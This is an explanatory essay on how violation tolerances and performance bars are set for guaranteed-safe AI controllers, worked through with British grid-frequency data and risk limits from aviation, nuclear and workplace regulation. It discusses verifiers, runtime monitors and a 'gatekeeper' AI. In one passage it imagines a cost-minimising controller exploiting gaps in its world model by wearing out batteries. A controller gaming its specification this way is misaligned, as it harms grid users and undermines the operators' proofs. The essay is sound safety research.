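# How acceptable violation probabilities and performance bars are set for guaranteed-safe AI controllers, and what competition does to them

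## What a guaranteed-safe controller is and the two numbers it needs

A guaranteed-safe controller is an AI system that its operators deploy only once they have a proof, or a sound mathematical bound, that it will meet a written safety requirement with high enough probability. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave a family of research proposals based on this idea a common name and definition. They argue that testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want AI to follow the example of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent a decade once engineers had a better theory of why bridges stand.

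A safety proof leaves two numbers for people to choose. The violation tolerance, δ, is the highest probability of breaking the safety requirement that they will accept over a stated unit of exposure, such as a year of operation. The performance bar, t, is the lowest task performance a controller must reach to be worth using.

### The components, on an electricity grid

Britain's electricity alternates at 50 hertz (cycles per second). When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency drops. The legal band is 49.5 to 50.5 hertz, according to the *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), an annual assessment by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid. At 48.8 hertz, automatic equipment starts cutting customers off. An AI that balanced the grid would read the sensors and decide, second by second,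 which batteries to discharge, which power stations to turn up and how much reserve to hold. Its makers would need three things to certify it.

A guaranteed-safe controller needs a world model, a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings. For a power grid, this covers generators, lines and demand, and how each can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues define the model as a function m that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because only some uncertainties can be given reliable probabilities. Engineers can estimate from records how often a gas turbine trips, but nobody has good estimates of how likely millions of households are to respond to a new tariff in any particular way. The model can therefore list the possible responses without assigning them probabilities, and the controller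 has to be safe under every one.

Such a model can still be wrong, which weakens the guarantee. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. If ε is one in a million, a flawless proof guarantees only about a 92 percent probability that the controller will meet its specification for the whole day.

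The makers also need a safety specification, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. Grids already have something close to one. In a 2026 review for Ofgem, the energy regulator, Keith Bell describes the British standard as a set of "secured events" that might hit the system, with limits on their effects, such as a minimum frequency. If a listed event would break a limit, NESO has to change how it is running the grid so that the limit would hold. In the formal version, the specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. A policy, π, is the controller's rule for choosing its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. For the grid, the number would naturally be the probability that the frequency stays within its limits.

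The last part is the verifier, the procedure that proves or bounds that number. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and count only levels 8 and above as strong. Level 0 gives no quantitative guarantee, and higher levels use standard tests and then automated attacks. At level 9, the true probability of failure can never exceed the verifier's figure, and at level 10, people can also read and check the proof.

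The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, is trying to make all this practical through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, which includes grid balancing among its possible demonstrations. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI built to understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. One part of the gatekeeper helps people write the world model and the specification, another searches for proofs, and a third trains a powerful model into a network simple enough to verify. Because a grid can't simply be switched off when a check fails, control would pass to a backup policy that is safe in more situations but worse at the task.

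In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's when the programme changed course, Ammann accepts that directly proving stability for a neural network in charge of a power grid may be intractable. The alternative is a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If it falls along every path the system can take, the system must settle. Finding such a function for a large grid may take an enormous search, which an AI can do. Checking it takes much less computation, and only the checker has to be trustworthy.

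In Dalrymple's scheme, deployment goes ahead if the share of unsafe outcomes is at most p percent. The p stays a letter.

### The permissible set

The formal definition has the same gap. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩ of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier, such that the verifier's result V_ψ(π, m) lies in "some permissible set", but they do not say which results the set contains. Elsewhere they write that the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation, which addresses who should choose but leaves the choice open.

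When ψ is a probability of staying safe, the sensible permissible set is the interval from 1 − δ to 1, so choosing the set means choosing δ. The verifier generally returns a range of values, because it bounds the probability without computing it exactly, and the whole range has to fall inside the interval. A controller that is safe enough will still fail if the verifier's bounds are too loose. Imprecision in the proof methods therefore uses up part of any tolerance.

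NESO's figures illustrate what choosing δ involves, although they describe a grid run by people. NESO secures the system against every failure of a single unit but leaves some simultaneous failures uncovered, because covering them all would cost about £20 million a year and at times require more fast-acting reserve than the market can supply. With that policy alone, its model predicts that the grid's frequency will fall below 49.2 hertz about once in 7 years. Adding 200 megawatts of reserve costs £3.23 million a year and lengthens the interval to 23 years. Another 100 megawatts costs a further £1.61 million a year and lengthens it to 28. NESO judged 200 megawatts the most balanced option, though someone slightly more averse to blackouts could reasonably have chosen 300.

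Ofgem, the regulator, accepted NESO's choice in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), five months after rejecting the proposal and asking for clearer evidence. In the formal definition's terms, once in 23 years is a δ of about 4 percent per year, and the permissible set runs from roughly 0.96 to 1. Bell's review, as Ofgem summarizes it, also called for a sector-wide discussion of which risks are acceptable, so the industry had not settled the question despite decades of practice.

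The same report shows that such a number depends on the world model as well as the grid. A year earlier, NESO had estimated that, before any extra reserve, the grid's frequency would fall below 49.2 hertz once in 27 years. The new estimate for the same case was once in 7.3 years, because NESO had reviewed the record of simultaneous failures and now expected the larger ones once in 1.3 years instead of once in 20. NESO said the grid had become no less secure. Only the world model had changed, so a controller held to a tolerance of once in 20 years would have passed under the old model and failed under the new one.

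### The performance bar

A tolerance alone does little to narrow the choice of controller. NESO compared four policies for the grid's minimum inertia, the momentum of heavy spinning machines that slows any change in frequency. Suppose four controllers are up for approval, each running the grid at one of those four minimums.

| Minimum inertia (GVA.s) | Predicted fall below 49.2 Hz | Annual cost of controls |
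|---|---|---|
| 140 | once in 7.40 years | £524 million |
| 120 | once in 7.28 years | £266 million |
| 110 | once in 7.25 years | £198 million |
| 102 | once in 7.24 years | £170 million |

All four pass if the tolerance is one such fall in seven years. The first costs three times as much as the last and is barely safer. A buyer who looked only at the safety proof would have no reason to prefer either, so the buyer needs a second number, the performance bar. If performance is measured by low cost, the bar might be that the controls cost no more than £200 million a year.

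The formal definition has no separate place for the performance bar. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements of correct behaviour, and several of their examples include the task in the specification. The household robot has to clean rooms as well as harm no one, and the data-centre manager has to allocate computing power efficiently. ARIA's programme has its own performance criteria. The controller has to meet the bar whether or not it is part of the specification. But including it makes the two numbers harder to keep apart, because a change to the specification can alter the required performance while still being called a safety requirement.

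### Satisficing, maximization and where the search stops

With the bar at £200 million, two of the four controllers qualify. An operator could satisfice, which means accepting either one because it is good enough, or maximize, which means comparing them and taking the cheapest. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) described the "economic man" of traditional theory as a maximizer who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which course of action best satisfies them. Simon argued that real people and firms lack the knowledge and computing power to maximize, so they satisfice. In his account, the standard for "good enough" rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

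Simon's choosers satisfice because they cannot do better, whereas the designers of guaranteed-safe AI want systems to stop searching even when they could do better. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore exclude unbounded evaluations of the world from safety specifications. They explain in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure".

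The worry behind the footnote is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A specification nearly always contains proxies for what people care about. A proxy may track the real thing well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so when a capable system searches hard for high scores. An AI told to minimise the cost of balancing may find savings that wear out batteries in a way that the world model leaves out. If it only has to keep the cost under £200 million, and ordinary methods can achieve that, it has no need to look for such savings.

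A designer who asks for the highest possible probability of safety has no obvious point at which to stop searching. Probability cannot exceed 1, but no real grid can reach that limit because its chance of failure is never zero. A tolerance above zero gives the designer a stopping point. The performance bar does the same for cost, which could otherwise always be cut further. Both numbers replace "as much as possible" with a condition that a controller either meets or fails.

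The two numbers allow developers to stop searching once a controller meets them, but don't require them to stop. The framework doesn't restrict how the AI at its core is produced, so a developer could train a controller for the lowest attainable cost, submit it, and pass. The verifier would check only that it clears the threshold. Satisficing therefore also depends on developers being willing to stop when they have a controller that is good enough.

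That willingness depends on how much slack the bar leaves. In the grid example the best available controller costs £170 million and the bar is £200 million, which leaves £30 million of slack. If the permitted cost were lowered to £170 million, the operator would still be asking only for a controller that met the bar, but only one would, and a maximizer would have picked the same one. If several firms were selling controllers, each would have a reason to advertise a lower cost than its rivals, and buyers might come to treat the best offer as the minimum they would accept. The firms might also press for a looser tolerance, since a controller that may fail more often can hold less reserve. Would this competition push the two numbers until satisficing no longer differed from maximizing?

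## What a tolerated probability of violation measures

NESO's tolerance of one frequency fall in 23 years is measured in falls per year on the whole British grid, but a tolerance of "one in a million" has no unit unless it specifies what the million counts. If 100,000 copies of a controller each act once a second all year, the number of violations a one-in-a-million tolerance allows depends on that unit.

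| One violation per million... | One controller | All 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| actions | 32 a year | 3.2 million a year |
| hours of operation | one in 114 years | 876 a year |
| controller-years | one in a million years | one in 10 years |
| fleet-years | one in 100 billion years | one in a million years |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about three trillion, but a developer could truthfully describe either as "one in a million".

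A violation probability stated "per deployment" is unclear unless the length of a deployment is also stated. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certifying a controller for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. Short periods are easier to verify, but the risk still adds up across renewals. If a controller has a tolerated violation probability δ of one in 10,000 per day and is renewed daily for a year, the chance of a violation during that year is up to 3.6 percent.

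A single δ also counts all violations equally, however severe they are. If the limit is 49.2 hertz, a brief dip to 49.1 hertz counts the same as a national blackout. This is why some industries set separate limits on how often events of different severities may occur.

### Copies and shared faults

Take a much stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁹ per hour, one violation in a billion hours, a figure familiar from aircraft certification. With 100,000 copies running for 8,760 hours a year, the expected number of violations is

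10⁻⁹ × 100,000 × 8,760 = 0.876 a year.

If violations occur independently, the chance of a year without any is e^(−0.876), or about 42 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 58 percent. To hold that chance to 1 percent, a regulator would have to require about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour from each copy, which is nearly 90 times stricter. If sales then doubled, the regulator would have to halve that limit, even though the controller had not changed.

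The expected number of violations, 0.876 a year, is the same whether or not they are independent, but the 58 percent chance of at least one assumes independence. Copies of an AI controller share a neural network, a world model and a proof, so a mistake in any of these is present in all 100,000. In the extreme case, every violation comes from a condition that hits all the copies at once, such as a date that the software mishandles. The chance of any violation in a year then falls to about one in 114,000, but all 100,000 controllers would fail together. For a power grid, this is far worse than scattered failures, because an operator can hold enough reserve to cover the loss of one unit but not of all of them. A tolerance stated per copy does not distinguish the two cases, so a regulator would also need to limit how many copies may fail at once.

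Shared faults also weaken backups. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². They give the example of several AI models checking the same input for malicious content. Two checkers that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss one in a million. But if a tenth of the attacks that fool one checker also fool the other, the pair misses one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Models trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and it is hard to say how many. Even with decades of grid records, NESO raised its estimate for the larger simultaneous failures about fifteenfold in its review.

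### The proved bound and the real risk

Even a flawless proof guarantees real-world safety only with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the maximum chance of a model error at each of n steps. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee falls to about 37 percent after a million steps. A controller that acts once a second takes that many steps in less than twelve days.

Most proofs also allow some probability of violation within the model, so the two risks have to be combined. The controller is certain to stay safe if the model holds at every step and the controller meets its specification in the world that the model describes. The model holds throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Given that it does, the controller meets the specification with probability at least 1 − δ. So

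P(violation) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ + nε.

The last expression is the easiest to use and is close to the exact bound when both terms are small. The next table applies the exact bound to 10,000 steps (a little under three hours at one step per second), with ε set to one in a million.

| Proved δ | Bound on real violations |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.985% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.094% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.005% |
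| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.995% |

Going from the first row to the second nearly halves the bound, but going from the third to the fourth, which makes δ a hundred times stricter, lowers it by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Once δ is well below nε, making it stricter barely lowers the bound, and effort would be better directed at improving the model. The model can have a large effect. When NESO revised its model, the expected number of frequency falls rose, and the increase was slightly larger than the reduction that 200 megawatts of extra reserve would bring.

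The formula misses one exception. Holding more reserve to meet a stricter δ gives an operator some protection against events that the model leaves out, but meeting it with a better proof about the same controller does not.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect, since it treats every model error as a violation, though most errors do no harm. A guarantee of 37 percent is therefore a lower limit on the chance that the controller avoids a violation, not a prediction that it will fail 63 percent of the time. But ε may be too optimistic, because engineers estimate it from records made before the controller was in use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe test miles may stop being good evidence of a self-driving car's safety if other drivers get used to the cars and become more aggressive around them. A grid controller could likewise change how battery owners or households behave.

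Monitoring can reduce the damage. Ammann wants software to check, while a system runs, whether incoming observations still fit the model. If such a monitor caught 99 percent of model errors in time for a backup controller to take over safely, the effective ε would fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸, and the guarantee after a million steps would rise from 37 to 99 percent. The monitor would improve real safety far more than any tightening of δ, provided that the backup doesn't depend on the same mistaken model.

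### Averages, worst cases and estimates

Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to rest on a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. The same δ means something different in each case. Suppose engineers have ten models of how households will respond to a new electricity tariff. Under nine of them, the controller has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its limits. Under the tenth, the chance is 1 percent. If the tolerance is 0.5 percent, the controller passes on the equally weighted average, which is about 0.1 percent, but fails on the worst case.

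Averaging over the models requires weights, which the engineers may have no good basis for choosing. Using the worst case avoids this problem, but the result then depends entirely on which models they include. If they add a far-fetched eleventh model, there might be no controller that passes, and if they drop the awkward tenth, the figures will no longer show the problem. Dalrymple points to a possible compromise, minimax weighted expected regret. For each model, it measures how much worse a policy does than the best available policy would and scales the result by the model's plausibility. The policy is then judged by its worst score.

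Dalrymple wants the limit on the probability of unsafe outcomes to hold for every plausible starting condition, whereas ordinary AI evaluations sample answers to a finite list of questions. A system with an average failure rate of 0.1 percent could fail every time in one starting condition out of a thousand. That may be tolerable if conditions arise at random, but not if an attacker can choose them.

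The figure may also be an estimate rather than a bound. Verifiers at levels 6 and 7 on the scale from the previous section would converge on the right answer if they ran forever, but they give no bound on the error when they are stopped. Level 8 adds that bound. After public feedback, Dalrymple widened ARIA's original programme to include level 7, provided the method deliberately searched for bad cases.

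If a controller fails in one run out of a million, a million simulated runs have a 37 percent chance of containing no failure. Counting failures would then give an estimated risk of zero. A sound bound (level 9) can't understate the risk this way, but it may overstate the risk enough that a good controller is rejected.

### Harm compared with what

A limit on total harm covers everything that goes wrong while the controller is in charge. Dalrymple proposed a narrower limit, on the probability that the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Ammann also uses the AI doing nothing as the baseline.

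Suppose human operators would let a blackout happen in 4 of the next 100 years. An AI controller would let one happen in 3, and the humans would have prevented one of those 3 blackouts. The controller's total risk is then 3 percent a year, its added harm is 1 percent, and its net effect is an improvement of one percentage point. With a tolerance of 2 percent, the controller would fail on total risk but pass on added harm. With a tolerance of 0.5 percent, it would fail on both, although the country would have fewer blackouts than under the human operators.

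"Doing nothing" is a poor baseline for measuring the harm an AI grid controller causes. If the controller did nothing, the grid would soon collapse, so nearly every blackout the AI caused would have happened anyway and the added harm would be close to zero. A sensible comparison would use the present operators or the backup controller. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that allows this. Under it, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative event would have led to a better one. People have to choose the default for each context, and a low default can allow as much harm as a loose δ.

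### What current methods can certify

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, a well-studied way to prove that a neural-network controller's probability of violation is at most δ. The controller has to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. The proof assigns every state a nonnegative number V. V is at most 1 in every possible starting state and at least 1/δ in every unsafe state, and it falls on average at each step until the system reaches the target.

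The same argument applies to a gambler who starts with £1, can't borrow, and plays only games that lose money on average. The gambler's chance of ever holding £1,000 is at most one in 1,000. Likewise, if V starts at 1 or below, it has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ, so the system has at most a probability δ of ever becoming unsafe.

In practice, one neural network is the controller and a second learns V. A verifier divides the possible states into small cells, checks the conditions on each, and sends any failures back for more training. Žikelić and colleagues certified success probabilities of 93.3 percent for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1 percent for balancing a pendulum upright and 90.4 percent for steering around obstacles. A system's dimension is the number of quantities needed to describe its state, which is two for a pendulum (its angle and speed) and thousands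 for a national grid.

Small tolerances take a lot of computation to prove this way. If δ is one in a million, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and the verifier needs very small cells to check such a steep function. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) trained the network on the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. They also found tighter limits on how steep their networks could be. With both changes, they certified 99.9999 percent on all four of their two-dimensional tasks, typically in under three minutes.

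Extra dimensions are harder to handle than smaller tolerances. Dividing each dimension into a hundred parts makes 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 10 billion in five. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024) extended the approach to systems that change continuously in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*. When Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) tested that method in *Training with Hard Constraints*, it ran out of memory at three dimensions. Kong's group built the conditions into training and split cells only where necessary, which let them reach five dimensions at 95 percent after about 32 hours of computing. They also trained a controller to take a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft from near-hover into forward flight, again at 95 percent.

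| Work | System | Dimensions | Certified probability | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Žikelić and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | sound |
| Badings and colleagues | four small tasks | 2 | 99.9999% | sound |
| Badings and colleagues | preliminary test | 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 runs | sound |
| Kong and colleagues | tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 95% | sound |
| Kong and colleagues | random-growth model | 5 | 95% | sound |
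| Kong and colleagues | random-growth model | 10 | over 99.99% | statistical |

The last row has the weakest guarantee, although it looks like the best result. To reach ten dimensions, Kong and colleagues checked a random sample of states instead of every cell. With their larger sample, they have extremely high confidence that the conditions hold in all but at most about 0.013 percent of the space. They guarantee nothing in the remaining region, and the figure of over 99.99 percent is valid only if the conditions hold there too.

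Each of these probabilities applies to a single attempt at a task. If a controller certified at 99.9999 percent repeated its task every minute, it would make 525,600 attempts a year, and the proof would allow up to a 41 percent chance of at least one failure. At 95 percent, the aircraft could fail in one transition out of 20. Kong and colleagues saw no failures when they simulated the aircraft, so the true rate may be far lower than the proof allows.

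The guarantee also weakens as tasks get longer. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives a guarantee over H steps of the form γ − α − Hβ, where γ is the certificate's minimum value at the start, α is a fixed allowance for approximation and β is an allowance for each step. If β is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability falls by 10 percentage points over 1,000 steps and reaches zero by 10,000. Fitting a separate certificate to each step gives tighter bounds, but for 100 steps it multiplies the worst-case computation by about a million. In tests reported in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026), single certificates gave low bounds on long or high-dimensional problems despite heavy computation, while time-varying ones came close to the simulated rates.

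Researchers are trying to find certificates with less effort. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved that under suitable rewards, the value function that reinforcement learning already estimates can be turned directly into a certificate of success with probability 1. So far they have tested this only on a small grid world. Such a certificate would reduce only δ to zero, and the nε term would remain.

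Size is much less of a problem for monotone systems, in which a state that starts higher than another in every respect stays at least as high. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses this property to reduce verification to checking a finite number of points along a boundary. The method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 dimensions, and the benchmarks also included power-system models. It proves safety against every disturbance in a permitted range, so it gives no probability, and a grid with an arbitrary neural controller may not be monotone. For general systems, the sound results above cover at most five dimensions, and none comes close to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

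### The charge of false precision

A critic could accept all these proofs and still object that "10⁻⁹ per hour" sounds like a measurement of the world but is calculated from a model. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They concede that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They also mention formally verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs about the software did not cover.

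Other verified software has held up well. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attack on real machines, including a manned helicopter. So a proof about a model can improve security in practice, though this record doesn't provide a way to quantify the improvement.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. Second, the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be possible only in a world predictable enough to model. I think this reply is the weakest, because an attacker needs to predict only one route that works, while a verifier has to cover them all. Third, every approach to safety rests on assumptions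 about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

That last reply defends the method better than it defends the number, because stating an assumption doesn't make it accurate. Very small values of ε are also almost impossible to check. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model errs less than once in a billion steps, engineers would need about three billion steps without an error, which would take 95 years at one step a second. Below some level, ε is a judgement, and a developer competing for approval has a motive to set it too low. An honest claim of 10⁻⁹ would therefore include its unit, the models it covers and the ε behind it, which in many cases would be larger than 10⁻⁹.

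The figures are probably more reliable for comparing controllers than for promising a level of safety. When NESO compared reserve policies, it ran them all through the same model, so a mistake in the model could affect them all similarly. The comparison becomes unreliable if developers have optimized one controller much harder against the model than another, because optimizing for a score makes it a worse measure of real performance (Goodhart's law).

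## How other safety-critical fields arrive at an acceptable risk figure

Regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have set numerical risk limits for decades. They have based these limits on surveys, cost–benefit analysis, the records of existing systems and the risks people already run. For the same hazard, these methods can produce limits that differ by a factor of millions.

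### Risks that people already run

Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, argued that society uses trial and error to find an acceptable balance between the benefits of technology and the accidental deaths it causes. If so, accident records show how much risk people will tolerate. He used figures for activities such as driving, flying and using electricity to suggest that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

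Starr's numbers did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen refitted his data in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). His curve for imposed hazards had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, was placed arbitrarily because it had no benefit figure. When they fitted only the other three, acceptable risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with a best-fitting power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. The two fitted curves cross, so acceptable voluntary and imposed risks do not differ by a constant factor of 1,000. Otway and Cohen also questioned Starr's estimate of the value of electricity, which came to about $1,000 per person a year by his method and $100 by another. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes it a thousandfold.

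The approach also assumes that people exposed to a risk have agreed to it, but many may not know about it or may have no alternative.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues used questionnaires to ask people about the risks around them. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reviewed that survey and later ones. Respondents consistently thought that the current risks of most activities were too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society had already found a good balance between risk and benefit. They accepted more risk from activities they considered highly beneficial, but their tolerance also depended on how familiar and controllable a hazard seemed, whether it could cause a catastrophe, and whether the risk was distributed fairly.

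In a study published in 2019, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu showed 499 people various rates of traffic accidents and asked whether they would accept them, either from driverless cars or from human drivers. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable, and half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundred times lower than it is today. Respondents did not have to pay for the safety they asked for, and some might settle for less if they did.

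### The British rule

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), combines fixed limits with a cost test. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions.

| Individual's yearly risk of death | Region |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 (workers) or 1 in 10,000 (public) | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Between these limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
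| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE chose one in a million because it is very small compared with the background risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. People also readily accept risks of that size from gas and electricity. HSE based the upper limits on the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries are well below them. Even in construction, only about 1 worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999–2000.

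In the middle region, regulators mainly check whether an operator has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator must adopt every further safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. To compare costs with lives, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

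The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which applies the same rule to reactors, has no formula for "grossly disproportionate". ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) starts from a factor of 10 for high risks, a figure taken from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. At that factor, an operator might have to spend up to £10 million to prevent one expected death.

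NESO's reserve figures show how such a test would work on the electricity grid. The first 200 megawatts of extra reserve cost roughly £35 million for each time they prevent the grid's frequency from falling below 49.2 hertz. The next 100 megawatts would cost roughly £200 million per fall prevented. Under ordinary cost–benefit analysis, that extra 100 megawatts would be worth buying only if one such fall did more than £200 million of harm. A disproportion factor of 10 would lower that threshold to £20 million.

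### A tolerance that keeps tightening

ALARP sets no risk level at which an operator may stop making improvements. ONR's inspectors generally stop pressing for them once a risk is broadly acceptable, but the operator still has a legal duty to make any that are reasonably practicable. The rule therefore does not give designers a fixed δ at which they can stop searching for safer controllers.

The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by a government taskforce, argued that ALARP sometimes pushes risks ever lower for negligible benefit. One of its examples is ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts for the yearly dose to anyone outside a nuclear site. This corresponds to HSE's one-in-a-million risk, because the standard model of radiation harm puts the added risk of fatal cancer at 5 percent per sievert (0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts). The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts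 a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds 0.08. In 2006 regulators lowered their dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the harm had hardly changed.

The tolerated risk had therefore come to depend on what the industry could already achieve. If a regulator tightened a controller's δ in this way, fewer controllers would pass and those that did might cost more, which would leave them less margin above the performance bar. Supporters of ALARP can reply that a precaution should become compulsory once it is cheap, and ONR expects good practice to change with technology. ONR also treats most of its numerical targets as guidance for inspectors, but the taskforce found that companies and inspectors often treat them as requirements.

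The taskforce considered a fixed "safe harbour", a risk level that would automatically count as low enough, but settled on a presumption that broadly acceptable risks satisfy the rule unless there are strong reasons to think otherwise. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and wanted an expert panel to report on tolerable risk by June 2026. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

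### Limits on large accidents

A limit on individual risk can miss a hazard that is small for each person but could kill many people at once. Regulators therefore also use F–N curves, which plot the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is expected there more often than once in 5,000 years.

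HSE based this general limit on a political decision about industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed studies of the danger, and ministers judged that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

To extend the limit to other sizes of accident, someone has to choose a slope. Suppose the line has the form F(N) = k/Nᵃ and passes through HSE's point. An accident that kills ten times as many people then has to be ten times rarer if a is 1, and a hundred times rarer if a is 2.

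| Deaths in one accident | Tolerable frequency, a = 1 | Tolerable frequency, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 20,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 2 million years |

The steeper line suits a society that strongly prefers many small accidents to one large one. Slovic and colleagues doubt that any formula based only on deaths can capture an accident's harm to society. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths but greatly affected the whole nuclear industry.

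### Starting from an existing record

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic system failure, one in a billion flight hours, comes from the accident record. According to guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart, older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

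The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, adopted in 1986, limit the risk from reactors to a small fraction of the risks people already face. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit works out at 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal limits the added risk of fatal cancer to 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes. Deaths this rare are hard to count or predict, so the commission's staff also use an intermediate benchmark, that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

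### What each method would allow a grid controller

To compare the methods, suppose the violation is a national blackout that kills 100 people in a population of 68 million and costs the economy £5 billion. Suppose also that the present human operators would have one every 100 years, and that each halving of the frequency of blackouts costs £10 million a year.

If each life counts as £1 million, a blackout does £5.1 billion of harm. Halving the frequency of blackouts saves £25.5 million a year on average, and halving it again saves about £12.8 million, so both reductions are worth their cost. A third halving would save only £6.4 million, less than it would cost, so ordinary cost–benefit analysis justifies reducing the frequency only to once in 400 years. With a disproportion factor of 10, the operator would have to pay for three more halvings, which would reduce the frequency to once in 3,200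 years.

| Method | National blackouts allowed |
|---|---|
| British upper limit for the public (1 in 10,000 per person) | 68 a year |
| Electricity's existing death risk (1 in a million per person) | about two every 3 years |
| US nuclear goal (5 in 10 million per person) | about one every 3 years |
| As safe as the present operators | once in 100 years |
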